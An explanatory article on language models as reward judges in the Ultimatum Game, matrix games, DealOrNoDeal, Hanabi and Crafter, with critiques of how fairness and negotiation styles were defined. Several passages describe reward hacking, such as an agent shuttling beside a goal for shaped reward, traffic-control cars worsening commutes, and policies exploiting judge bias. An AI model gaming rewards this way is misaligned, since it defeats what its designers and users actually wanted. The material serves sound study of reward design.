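# Language models and caption similarity as reward signals in negotiation, cooperative games and Crafter

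## Rewards, stand-in rewards and the games used to test them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. In chess, the reward can be the result of the game. Nobody has a good formula for goals such as "negotiate versatilely" or "explore sensibly", so in 2023 several research groups tried to generate the reward with large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word.

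### A player, a corridor and a tree

A player, or *agent*, starts at the left end of a corridor of five squares, with a tree at the right end. The player's current square is the *state*, and the possible *actions* are a step left and a step right. Reaching the tree earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, or *episode*. Every other step gives 0. The *policy* is the rule the player uses to choose actions. At first it may choose between left and right at random. Training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely, until the player steps right on every square.

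Without discounting, a player that wanders for an hour before reaching the tree earns as much as one that walks straight there. *Discounting* makes earlier rewards worth more by multiplying a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. A sequence of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃, … is then worth R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … If γ is 0.9 and reaching the tree earns a reward of 1, a straight walk of four steps is worth 0.9³, or 0.73, and a meandering walk of ten steps is worth 0.9⁹, or 0.39. Training aims to maximize the expected value of this sum, so an agent can learn to take steps that bring no immediate reward but lead to one later.

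An agent that picks actions at random will soon find a tree four steps away. Random choice fails when rewards are sparse, meaning that the agent must do many things right before it receives any reward. Until then every episode scores 0, so the agent can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In a game with 17 actions to choose from, a particular sequence of ten actions comes up at random about once in two trillion tries. Usually many different sequences would work, so the real odds are better. But Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that most sequences lead to the same few dull outcomes. For example, nearly anything a humanoid robot tries makes it fall over rather than walk.

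The tree gives a *binary reward*, 0 or 1. A *dense reward* arrives at many steps, often with graded values, so the agent can learn from it long before it succeeds. But if a designer adds half a point for every step to the right, the best policy is to walk to the square beside the tree and step back and forth forever, which is worth 3.08, against 2.45 for finishing the walk. At a tenth of a point per step, finishing is worth more (1.07 against 0.62), but the designer of a larger game can rarely calculate this in advance. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states the general rule that each component added to speed up learning is one more thing for the policy to exploit.

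### When the reward is a stand-in

The half point is a *proxy reward*, which stands in for what the user wants and may differ from it. The player moving back and forth beside the tree is *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward in ways that do not serve its purpose.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. If all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy that isn't just a rescaling of the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant.

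*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a less demanding definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking has occurred if training on the proxy yields a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy did. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars regulate the flow among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, which is sensible because the two go together among ordinary drivers. After training, they no longer did, and commutes were worse than under the base policy. Hacking also occurred in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in a language model trained on human preferences.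 The definition excludes a reward equal to minus the true reward. Training on it would lower the true reward, but it isn't a proxy because the correlation is negative.

A language model's assessment is also a proxy for the true reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models such a score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. The bias may favour long or flattering answers, for example. Noise that favours no particular behaviour tends to average out over thousands of episodes, but a bias does not, because the agent can earn it repeatedly. In this model, reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term instead of the true reward.

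People use proxy rewards because the quality they want, such as versatility, is often hard to define. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) give the example of agents that negotiate salaries. A mother fighting for a livable wage may want a stubborn agent, while a new hire who values the relationship with the employer may want a versatile one. To evaluate their own agents, they defined a versatile agent as one that never makes the same proposal twice. An agent that makes a series of different random offers would meet this definition. Someone who asks for versatility probably wants a negotiator who will give up one thing to get another, which is much harder to write as a formula.

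"Fair" has several exact formulas, and they give different results. In the version of the game of Chicken that Kwon and colleagues use, two players each choose one of two actions, and the four combinations give the players rewards of (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0).

- If fair means the highest total, three outcomes tie at 4.
- If it means equal payoffs, (2, 2) qualifies, but so does (0, 0), where both players get nothing.
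- If it means the best result for whoever does worst, the rule named after the philosopher John Rawls, only (2, 2) is left.
- If it means Pareto-optimal, so that neither player can gain without the other losing, everything but (0, 0) passes.

A user who types "fair" has not said which.

### Where the language model comes in

A language model can serve as a *judge* during training. Kwon and colleagues show it a text account of what the agent did, along with the user's examples or description of the wanted behaviour, and turn its yes-or-no answer, the *verdict*, into a reward of 1 or 0. The verdict replaces the usual reward function.

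Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, keep the game's own reward. They use the language model to build a *prior policy*, which assigns a probability to each action given a person's instruction. Training pulls the agent towards those probabilities while it still learns from the game's score. This matters when many ways of playing score equally well but a human partner expects a particular one, so the team needs a shared *convention*.

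Du and colleagues have the language model read a description of the agent's surroundings and suggest goals, such as chopping down a tree. A *captioner*, a program or model that describes in words what the agent sees or has just done, then writes a sentence about each action. The agent gets a reward if that sentence is close enough in meaning to a suggested goal. The language model that suggested the goal does not check whether the agent achieved it.

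Errors have different effects in each arrangement. A wrong verdict from the judge goes straight into the reward with nothing to correct it, whereas the score can counteract a wrong prior. A silly goal wastes training time, and a bad text comparison rewards the agent for something it has not done. Hu and Sadigh criticise using a language model as the judge on roughly these grounds. They argue that because the verdict is the only signal, the model must understand the whole game and its history, which confines the method to small settings with few steps. That seems fair, but their own method needs an environment that already provides a useful reward, and no such reward exists for a style of negotiation.

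Two other techniques look similar. In one, a language model writes the reward function as program code, which a person can read before it is used to compute rewards in training. The language model still has to turn the goal into a formula. The other is the *reward model*, a network fitted to many human ratings, which developers use when they train chatbots on human feedback. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual assumption behind it: the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the true rewards of the two. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half; if they differ by 2, it is 88%. Fitting such a model takes very many comparisons, whereas Kwon and colleagues gave their judge at most ten examples, sometimes one or none, and did not retrain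 it.

### The five games

To check whether any of these signals can be trusted, researchers need something to compare them with. The games differ in how much of this they provide.

| Game | Do interests conflict? | Is a partner present? | Is there a true score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | Yes, over the split, though a rejection costs both players | In the rules, yes; in the 2023 experiment, only a list of random offers | Money, which does not settle what is fair |
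| Matrix games | Depends on the payoffs | In the rules, yes; in the 2023 experiment, the agent chose for both players | Payoffs, against which each definition of fairness can be checked |
| DealOrNoDeal | Partly | Yes | Points for the deal, none for the style |
| Hanabi | No | Yes | Yes, from 0 to 25 |
| Crafter | No other player to conflict with | No | Yes, 22 achievements |

In the **Ultimatum Game**, a Proposer receives a sum of money and offers a share to a Responder. If the Responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. A Responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people regularly reject offers they find insulting. Kwon and colleagues trained the Responder and specified five preferences for it to match: rejecting offers below 30% of the sum, below 60%, below $10, below $100, or anything other than an exact half, including an offer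 of 70%.

In **matrix games** such as Chicken, two players choose at the same time, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices. The experiments also used the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes. Kwon and colleagues simplified all four games by having their agent pick one of the four joint outcomes. This sets both players' moves at once, so the agent never has to predict what another player will do. The task therefore tests whether a language model can recognise a fair outcome, but not whether an agent can reach one with a player who wants a different one.

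**DealOrNoDeal** is a small negotiation game from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), in which two people divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10. Some items are worth something to both players, and the two can never both score 10. If they fail to agree, both get 0. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, the items are one book, one hat and three balls. The agent, Alice, values the hat at 7 and each ball at 1, and her partner, Bob, values the hat at 7 and the book at 3. The book should go to Bob and the balls to Alice, which leaves the hat to argue over. Whoever gets it scores 10, and the other scores 3. The original players typed ordinary English, but Alice and Bob choose from five coded moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end). Bob is a model that stays fixed while Alice trains.

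**Hanabi** is a cooperative card game. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to lay down each colour in order. With two players, each holds five cards and sees only the other's hand. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint, which names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. A hint uses one of eight tokens, and discarding a card or completing a colour recovers one. The team loses one of its three lives for each wrongly played card. It scores a point for every card laid down, up to 25, but scores 0 if it loses all three lives. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn that much earlier research counted the cards played before the failure, which makes older scores look better. They also calculate that a game allows at most 29 hints, too few to identify the colour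 and number of every card the team needs. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than it literally contains. They also draw inferences from other moves, but *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) notes that a teammate can easily mistake a subtle signal for a plain attempt to score or an error.

**Crafter** is a single-player game with no communication. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced it as a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new world of 64 by 64 squares, of which the agent sees an area nine squares wide and seven high. The agent must eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters. There are 22 achievements. Some are easy, such as collecting wood, while others require a long chain of earlier steps. A diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a furnace, which requires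 stone, which requires a wooden pickaxe, which requires a table. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost. An episode can last 10,000 steps, so the achievement rewards, at most 22 per episode, are very sparse.

Hafner also computes an overall score, a kind of geometric mean of the success rates that gives heavy weight to rare achievements. On the logarithmic scale he averages over, raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% adds about thirteen times as much as raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95%. Human experts scored 50.5%, the best learning agent of 2021 scored 10.0%, and random play scored 1.6%. Du and colleagues report a simpler measure, the average number of different achievements per episode, for agents that never see the list. They also replaced the original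 game's all-purpose "do" action, which means "attack" in front of a zombie and "eat" in front of a plant, with pairs of verbs and nouns. An agent can now try actions that don't work, such as eating a zombie. To make training easier, they increased the damage the player does and reduced the wood needed for a table from two pieces to one, so their counts are not directly comparable with results from the original game.

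## A language model's yes-or-no verdict as the reward

In Kwon and colleagues' method, the user only has to write a short text before training starts, because the judge's verdicts then supply the reward.

### From an episode to a 0 or a 1

The prompt has four parts. For the Ultimatum Game, they look roughly like this:

1. The task: P1 proposes how to split $10, P2 accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing.
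2. The user's examples or description. In one example, P1 offered 22 cents, P2 refused, and the user called this outcome desirable.
3. The episode as text: P1 offered 79 cents and P2 refused.
4. The question: is this outcome desirable?

The agent's own record of an episode consists of numbers, so a small program called a parser writes it out as text. A second parser searches the answer for "Yes" or "No" and returns 1 or 0. If ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₄ are the task, the user's text and the question, f is the first parser and g the second, the reward is

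g(LLM(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + f(episode) + ρ₄)),

where + joins texts together. Nothing in the formula depends on how the agent learns, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it.

Someone has to write both parsers by hand for each game. The judge's only information about an episode is the text from the first parser, so it can't reward or punish behavior that the text leaves out. When the answer contains neither "Yes" nor "No", Kwon and colleagues skip the episode in both training and evaluation. They say this is rare, but their accuracy figures therefore cover only the answers that the second parser could read.

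The task description may be the least important part of the prompt. Removing it from a prompt with one explained example raised the accuracy of the rewards by 8% on average, but removing it from a prompt with ten unexplained examples lowered accuracy by 4.4%.

The judge was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. The researchers set its temperature to 0, so it always chose the most likely next word instead of sampling.

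Kwon and colleagues measured *labelling accuracy*, which is how often the reward agrees with the true objective during training, and *agent accuracy*, which is how often the trained agent's behaviour meets that objective. Both measures require a true objective that a program can check, so the researchers wrote a formula for each preference. They used the formulas to score the results and to train a second set of agents that shows how well an agent does with perfect rewards.

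### One example and a reason

In the Ultimatum Game, the agent plays the Responder on behalf of a user who sets a minimum offer or insists on an exact half. A student might accept 30%, while a wealthier person might want at least 60%. Kwon and colleagues reason that people would struggle to name a threshold such as 32.4%, but can easily say which of several offers they would be happy with.

They gave GPT-3 either ten random proposals with yes-or-no labels or a single labelled proposal with a short explanation, then tested it on 50 other random proposals. They compared it with a small neural network trained by supervised learning on the same labelled examples. The network received the examples as numbers, without the explanation. The researchers kept the version of the network that did best on the 50 test proposals, which should, if anything, overstate its performance.

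With ten examples, the two did about equally well. This is unsurprising, because each preference is a simple cut-off that ten labelled offers narrow down. One example gives the network very little information. If the user wants 22 cents rejected, the threshold could be anywhere above 22 cents. GPT-3 stayed accurate with one example if the example included the explanation. Without the explanation, labelling accuracy fell by an average of 31.67% and agent accuracy by 28.8%.

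| Ultimatum Game, averages | GPT-3 as judge | Supervised network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling accuracy | 0.91 | 0.67 | – |
| Agent accuracy | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Since the two are level with ten examples, the gap in these averages must come from the single-example condition, so the content of the explanation matters. In the prompt that Kwon and colleagues print, the explanation is that P2 receives $0.22, which is less than $3, and should therefore reject. Three dollars out of ten is the 30% threshold, so GPT-3 only has to compare 79 cents with $3. A user who can write this explanation has already specified the threshold, which was supposed to be hard to do, even though no sentence states the rule and Kwon and colleagues say that the prompt never explicitly mentions the user's true objective.

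I would not call this a fair race between two learners, then, because one of them had the answer.

The language model's remaining advantage is practical, since a user can give it a reason in ordinary words, which the small network cannot take as input.

The exact-half preference is an even weaker test. GPT-3 and the network both scored 100% on it, and Kwon and colleagues leave it out of their charts. A random split in dollars and cents is rarely an exact half, so a model that rejected every split would probably score about as well.

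### Naming the objective without examples

For the matrix games, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 no examples, expecting it to have learned concepts such as Pareto-optimality from its training text. They listed the four joint outcomes of a game as options A to D and asked which of them met the objective. They then told the model to think step by step and started a definition for it to finish, such as "Rawlsian fairness is". GPT-3 answered for all four outcomes at once, so the prompt contained no episode. The researchers read the free-form answers themselves instead of using a parser. For comparison, they also asked which options the players should select, without mentioning an objective.

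The prompt never names the game, but GPT-3's training data probably included these payoffs many times in their usual order, so the researchers also tested a scrambled order. In their usual version of Chicken, both players get 2 if both choose action 1. In the scrambled version, that pair of actions pays 3 and 1, and a different pair pays 2 each. Naming the objective improved labelling accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points in the usual order and 36 in the scrambled one. Over both orders, labelling accuracy was 0.61 with the objective and 0.19 without it, and the agents scored 0.88 and 0.54, respectively.

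Kwon and colleagues suspect that scrambling hurt because GPT-3 partly relied on memory. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, found a similar weakness in a newer but small model, Qwen3.5-9B. They tested whether it could find an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The model did well on famous games, but on unnamed two-by-two games with random payoffs, the best of its four attempts came close to an equilibrium in only 34% of games. Choosing the action with the best worst case succeeded in 72%. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered the model's score to 10%, while training it on many solved games raised the score to 100%. Finding an equilibrium often requires randomising between actions, which is harder than spotting the largest total, so these figures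 don't carry over directly to a model judging fairness.

GPT-3 defined total welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality correctly, but wrongly described Rawlsian fairness as the least a player could get while the other player maximises their own reward. This resembles a separate concept in game theory, the payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the other does. The confusion is harmless in Chicken, because two players who each choose the safest action end up at (2, 2), which Rawls's rule also favours. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the safest action is to betray the other player, whereas Rawls's rule favours mutual cooperation.

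The researchers had also tuned the prompt's wording on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four games in the test.

### Why an agent can be right more often than its labels

The judge has to find every outcome that meets the objective, whereas the agent needs only one. Kwon and colleagues score the judge 0 if it names any wrong outcome, and give it partial credit if it names some of the right ones and no wrong ones. In Chicken, where the payoffs are (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0), a judge might name only (2, 2) whatever the objective.

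| Objective | Outcomes that meet it | Judge's score for naming only (2, 2) | Chance that a random choice meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Equality | (2, 2), (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rawlsian fairness | (2, 2) | 1 | 1/4 |
| Pareto-optimality | (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) | 1/3 | 3/4 |

The judge's average score is 0.54. An agent trained on its labels earns a reward only for choosing (2, 2), so it learns to make that choice and is right every time.

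The last column helps to interpret the published scores. With the textbook payoffs for the other three games, an agent that chooses at random meets the objective 45% of the time, so the 0.54 scored by agents trained without an objective is not much better than chance. The judge is much less likely to succeed by guessing. If it includes each option with probability 1/2 and k outcomes are correct, its expected score is 2^(k−1)/16, or 0.25 for the three welfare-maximising outcomes in Chicken. Averaged over the four games, this formula gives 0.125 for welfare and equality, 0.078 for Rawlsian fairness and 0.172 for Pareto-optimality, which exactly match the random scores that Kwon and colleagues report.

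A bigger problem is that (2, 2) meets all four objectives, as do mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and hunting together in Stag Hunt. In Battle of the Sexes, meeting at either place satisfies every objective except equality. An agent that ignored the user's words and always chose one of these outcomes would be right in 15 of the 16 combinations of game and objective, or 94%, compared with 88% for the agents trained on GPT-3's verdicts. Agent accuracy in these games therefore can't show that an agent follows one idea of fairness rather than another. Labelling accuracy is more informative, because the judge must include (0, 0) under equality and leave it out under Pareto-optimality.

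*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example in which each objective requires a different division. Two people divide three items. The first person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. The highest total comes from giving the first person 80 and the second 40. The worse-off person does best when the payoffs are 45 and 65. The payoffs can be exactly equal, at 35 each, but only if nobody gets the second item.

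The agent can settle on a poor outcome even if the judge makes no mistakes. Under equality, (2, 2) and (0, 0) both earn a reward of 1, so the agent has no reason to avoid (0, 0) and would count as fully accurate if it settled there. Under total welfare, it has no reason to prefer (2, 2) to (1, 3). A user who wants an equal split with a high total needs to ask for both.

Labelling accuracy counts all missed outcomes equally, but some affect learning much more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each output. In the simplest version of its model, training strengthens an output at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. An output with a probability of 50% and a reward 0.1 above average is strengthened at a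 rate of 0.05. A much better output, with a reward 0.9 above average but a probability of 1%, is strengthened at a rate of only 0.009. The agent can therefore keep producing mediocre outputs for a long time, and a judge that wrongly gives those outputs a low reward can speed up learning. The result applies only by analogy to the matrix-game agents, which were trained with DQN, a method that estimates the value of each action. It still supports the general point that the number of wrong labels doesn't by itself determine how good the agent will be.

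### Saved labels and no partner

Because one learner chooses for both players, a matrix game becomes a choice among four outcomes, with 500 tries to find one that earns a reward. The judge's labels already show which outcomes do. Chicken with two independent players is harder because (2, 2) is unstable. A player who expects the other to choose action 1 can get 3 instead of 2 by switching to action 2, which would leave an agent that had learned to aim for the fair outcome with 1. The Ultimatum Game experiment leaves out a similar difficulty, since a real Proposer would notice which offers fail and change them.

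In both experiments, Kwon and colleagues collected GPT-3's answers before training and used them as the rewards, to save on queries. The Responder trained for 10,000 steps, each a complete game. If all 50 proposals came up equally often, it saw each about 200 times, and any wrong label reinforced the same mistake each time. But the Responder could only accept or reject each proposal, which left 100 possible episodes, so it could not discover a new kind of behaviour that fooled GPT-3.

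A reward can be accurate on a fixed set of answers and still fail in training, because the policy moves to new kinds of answers and may find some that the reward overrates. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes this danger, which saved labels avoid. The researchers tested their own judge for this failure by checking all 25,600 answers in each training run against an answer key. They had adjusted the judge's probabilities beforehand on answers from four other language models. Its probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a more conventional judge, and its average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. So a judge can avoid this failure in live training, at least on questions with an answer key. The Ultimatum and matrix games give no evidence on this, although GPT-3 did judge new episodes during training in the negotiation experiment.

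### Newer models as judges of fairness

GPT-3's scores are now mainly of historical interest. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked newer models to predict the results of 121 board games before anyone had played them. The games were all variants of tic-tac-toe, and most were new. For 78 of them, the researchers could estimate the result under optimal play. GPT-5's predictions were close to that estimate for 88% of these games, and people's were close for 69%. GPT-4, answering without reasoning, was close for 60%, about the same as a simulation of random play.

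OpenAI's o3 matched human predictions better than the earlier models did, but GPT-5 matched them less well than o3, even though it was closer to the optimal result. This can be a drawback when the model stands in for a user, but not when it has to judge who wins under perfect play.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, ran a test much closer to the Ultimatum Game. Four pirates divide ten items, and one of them must say whether his share is acceptable, yes or no. In one example, he receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to him, a little more than a quarter of the treasure's $236 value. The researchers gave language models questions that 150 people had already answered, including some that asked whether the pirate wanted to swap shares. The models matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time. The small Phi-4-14B agreed most often, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the most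 recent model in the test, reached 61%. No model could have reached 100%, because people disagreed with each other. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people mostly gave the same answer.

The models were usually stricter than people. On one set of moderately fair shares, people accepted 80% when they saw only their own items and 86% when they saw everyone's, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% and 19%, respectively. A Responder trained on such verdicts would reject many offers that its user would accept.

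GPT-5.6-Terra wouldn't necessarily be a worse judge than GPT-3 in the original experiment, because Han and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion, whereas Kwon and colleagues gave theirs a user's examples to follow. The pirate test shows what a model may fall back on when the user's text doesn't set a standard. The standard then depends largely on the question. Han and colleagues read the reasoning of three models and found that the models usually compared the share with an equal or envy-free division when asked whether it was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when asked whether they wanted to swap. The question, which is the fourth part of the prompt, can therefore change the objective unintentionally.

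A model can also apply a different standard of fairness when it chooses an outcome than when it proposes one. Hosseini and Khanna found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely proposed the most equal division when equality was its only merit, but consistently preferred equal divisions when picking from a list. The matrix-game prompt also lists the possible outcomes, so its results may not hold for a judge that has to work out a fair alternative itself.

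A user can reduce this uncertainty by spelling out the standard. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) asked three models to divide items "fairly" without defining the word. GPT-4o achieved 92% of the highest possible total welfare, but only 35% on a measure of freedom from envy, where 100% means that nobody would envy another person's share once one item was removed from it. A standard algorithm scored 86% on welfare and 100% on freedom from envy. Defining the envy criterion in the prompt helped somewhat. Presenting the task as a purely mathematical problem, with no mention of fairness or of dividing goods, worked best for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured total welfare.

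This advice would have helped GPT-3 with Rawlsian fairness, which it had to define for itself. But a user who can write out the definition can also have a program compute it. For Chicken, one line of code can find the smaller payoff in each outcome and reward the outcome where it is largest. All the objectives in these two experiments have formulas like this, so the researchers could check the judge's answers, but they could also have trained these agents without a judge.

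## Rewarding a style of negotiation

In the Ultimatum and matrix games, GPT-3 finished labelling before the agent took any actions. For DealOrNoDeal, Kwon and colleagues had GPT-3 judge negotiations during training, as each one finished. They expected this to be harder for GPT-3 because a negotiation can last up to 100 moves and the prompt has to hold several complete negotiations. Language models of the time tended to lose track of the early parts of a long text.

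The goal was a style of bargaining, not a good deal. Alice had to learn to be versatile, a push-over, competitive or stubborn.

### One verdict for many moves

Two of the five coded moves, *propose* and *insist*, include a list of the items the player wants. After *end*, each player names a final division, and they reach a deal only if the two divisions are compatible.

The coded moves come from *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Their program translated a remark such as "I am willing to pay $15" into a code for proposing a price of 15. One component chose the code for the reply, and another turned that code into English. Separating these steps lowers the risk that the program's English deteriorates during reinforcement learning. Kwon and colleagues left out the English, so Alice can't be polite, give reasons or sound angry, and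 her style consists only of what she asks for and when she gives in.

Alice and Bob both start as imitators, trained to predict the next move in negotiations between people. Bob stays that way. Alice then bargains with him in 250 different situations, once in each, and learns from the results. The procedure closely follows Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, where Alice's reward was her points. If a negotiation lasts T steps, the credit for a move that Alice made at step t is

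γ^(T−t) × (r − μ),

where r is her result and μ is the running average of her results so far. To train a style, the researchers put the verdict, 1 or 0, in the place of the points.

Suppose that 30% of the verdicts so far were yes and that γ is 0.9. After another yes, Alice's last move gets a credit of 0.7, and a move four steps earlier gets 0.46. After a no, the same two moves get −0.3 and −0.20. The verdict applies to all her moves, regardless of which ones decided it. If she makes four different proposals and then repeats one, she has not been versatile, and training discourages the four good proposals along with the repeated one. This evens out over many negotiations, because varied proposals are more common in negotiations that get a yes, but 250 negotiations is not a lot.

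The prompt contained three example negotiations, each followed by a question, such as whether Alice is a stubborn negotiator, and an answer with a short reason. The researchers took the examples from an Alice trained on points and made sure that the three answers were not all the same. They did not give GPT-3 their definitions of the styles, but in the printed prompt for "stubborn", the reason for the one yes is that Alice "repeatedly suggested the same proposal", and the reason for both noes is that she did not. These reasons state the definition almost word for word, so the rule is in the explanation, as it was with the $3 in the Ultimatum Game.

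Each transcript also ends with the two players' scores on neighbouring lines, so GPT-3 only had to compare two numbers to decide whether Alice got more points than Bob.

### Four words and their definitions

The researchers used these definitions to score the labels and the agents:

| Style | Definition |
|---|---|
| Versatile | Alice does not make the same proposal more than once |
| Push-over | Alice gets fewer points than Bob |
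| Competitive | Alice gets more points than Bob |
| Stubborn | Alice repeatedly makes the same proposal |

Kwon and colleagues show one negotiation by each trained agent. All of them use the items from the earlier example: a hat worth 7 to both players, a book worth 3 to Bob alone, and three balls worth 1 each to Alice alone.

The competitive Alice first asks for the book and the balls, and Bob asks for the book and the hat. She then insists on the hat and all three balls. Bob agrees, which gives her 10 points and him 3. The push-over Alice makes the same first proposal and gets the same reply, but accepts it. She keeps the balls for 3 points, and Bob scores 10.

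These two outcomes fit the ordinary meanings of "competitive" and "push-over" reasonably well. But the players can't split the hat, so whoever gets it scores at least 7 and the other player scores at most 3. Any deal here therefore labels Alice either competitive or a push-over, however she behaves. She would be labelled a push-over even if she fought for the hat for 40 moves before losing it.

In one example in the "stubborn" prompt, Alice counts as a push-over even though she gets everything she insists on. There is one book, four hats and one ball. Bob values the book at 10 and everything else at 0, while Alice values the book at 3, each hat at 1 and the ball at 3. She insists on all the hats and the ball, and Bob agrees. She could only get more by taking the book, which would leave Bob with no points. She fits the definition of a push-over because she scores 7 and Bob scores 10, but the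 word usually means someone who gives in too easily, and the scores alone can't show that.

The definition of "competitive" is closer to ordinary usage, at least if the word describes someone who cares more about beating the other side than about doing well. A deal worth 1 to 0 counts as competitive, but one worth 8 to 9 does not.

The definitions of "versatile" and "stubborn" depend only on whether Alice repeats a proposal, not on the points. In the printed negotiation, the versatile Alice asks for the book and the hat, and Bob asks for the hat. She then asks for the book and two balls, and he agrees. She never repeats a proposal, but she gives up the hat and keeps a book that is worth nothing to her. Alice scores 2 and Bob scores 7. If she had traded the book for the third ball, both would have scored more, with 3 for Alice and 10 for Bob. Under the definition of "versatile", she has no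 reason to look for that trade.

Alice can pass as versatile without making a proposal, as long as she doesn't repeat anything. In the negotiation that GPT-3 judges at the end of the "stubborn" prompt, for example, Bob asks for all three balls and Alice agrees immediately, for a score of 1 to 9.

The stubborn Alice asks for the hat and one ball five times, and each time Bob asks for the hat. On her sixth turn she asks for the hat alone. Bob disagrees, and both score 0. Alice was stubborn, so the correct verdict is yes and the reward is 1. In the salary example, the same outcome would leave the mother without a job. Alice's demands weren't sensible either, because she left two balls unclaimed that Bob didn't want.

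"Repeatedly" is vague, but in the example labeled "yes", Alice makes the same proposal only twice. If twice is enough, every negotiation is either versatile or stubborn and never both, so the two styles use the same test with opposite answers.

Bargaining theory offers some support for the definition of "stubborn". *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) follows the usual assumption that an obstinate player demands the same price over time, whatever that price is. On this view, someone who keeps asking for too little is obstinate too.

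But people also call someone stubborn if they keep changing their offer and never accept a deal. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) measures changes of offer and acceptance separately. GPT-4o agents with a disagreeable personality moved away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, nearly as often as ordinary agents (95%), but accepted a deal in only 1%. A test for repeated proposals could easily classify such an agent as versatile.

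*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) treats stubbornness as a matter of degree, computing an index of rigidity from how offers move during a negotiation. People tended to hold firm for long stretches and then concede a lot at once, which gave them scores of 0.64 to 0.72, but they still settled in the middle of the bargaining range. GPT-4.1-mini, playing the buyer, scored 0.008, so it hardly held firm. Counting repeated proposals in Alice's transcripts would not distinguish a negotiator who holds out and then makes a well-timed concession from one who holds out until the talks collapse.

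### How well the agents learned

| DealOrNoDeal, averages over four styles | GPT-3 as judge | Supervised network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling accuracy | 0.90 | 0.50 | – |
| Agent accuracy | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

The supervised network, again trained without the explanations, labelled its three training examples perfectly but was right about half the time on new negotiations. Kwon and colleagues then gave it more labelled examples, with equal numbers of yes and no, and found that it needed hundreds to match GPT-3. The case for the language model is therefore stronger here than in the Ultimatum Game, where ten examples were enough for the network, because hardly anyone would label several hundred negotiations, though a user might well write three explanations.

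The agents trained on the true reward reached only 0.84, so perfect labels did not guarantee the right behaviour. Those trained to be competitive ended more of their negotiations in disagreement, and Alice does not beat Bob when there is no deal.

Kwon and colleagues say that an agent trained by GPT-3 can do better than one trained on the true reward, through reward hacking or chance. For "competitive" and "stubborn", GPT-3's labels were nearly perfect, so both agents were trained on practically the same reward, and chance seems the more likely reason. Each result rests on three training runs, and the accuracies vary by about 0.3 around their averages. The difference between 0.80 and 0.84 is therefore too small to mean much, but the difference between 0.80 and 0.33 is larger than this variation.

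The researchers also measured how the agents trained by GPT-3 bargained. *Advantage* is Alice's points minus Bob's, *diversity* is the share of Alice's moves in a negotiation that are unique, and the *agreement rate* is the share of negotiations that end in a deal.

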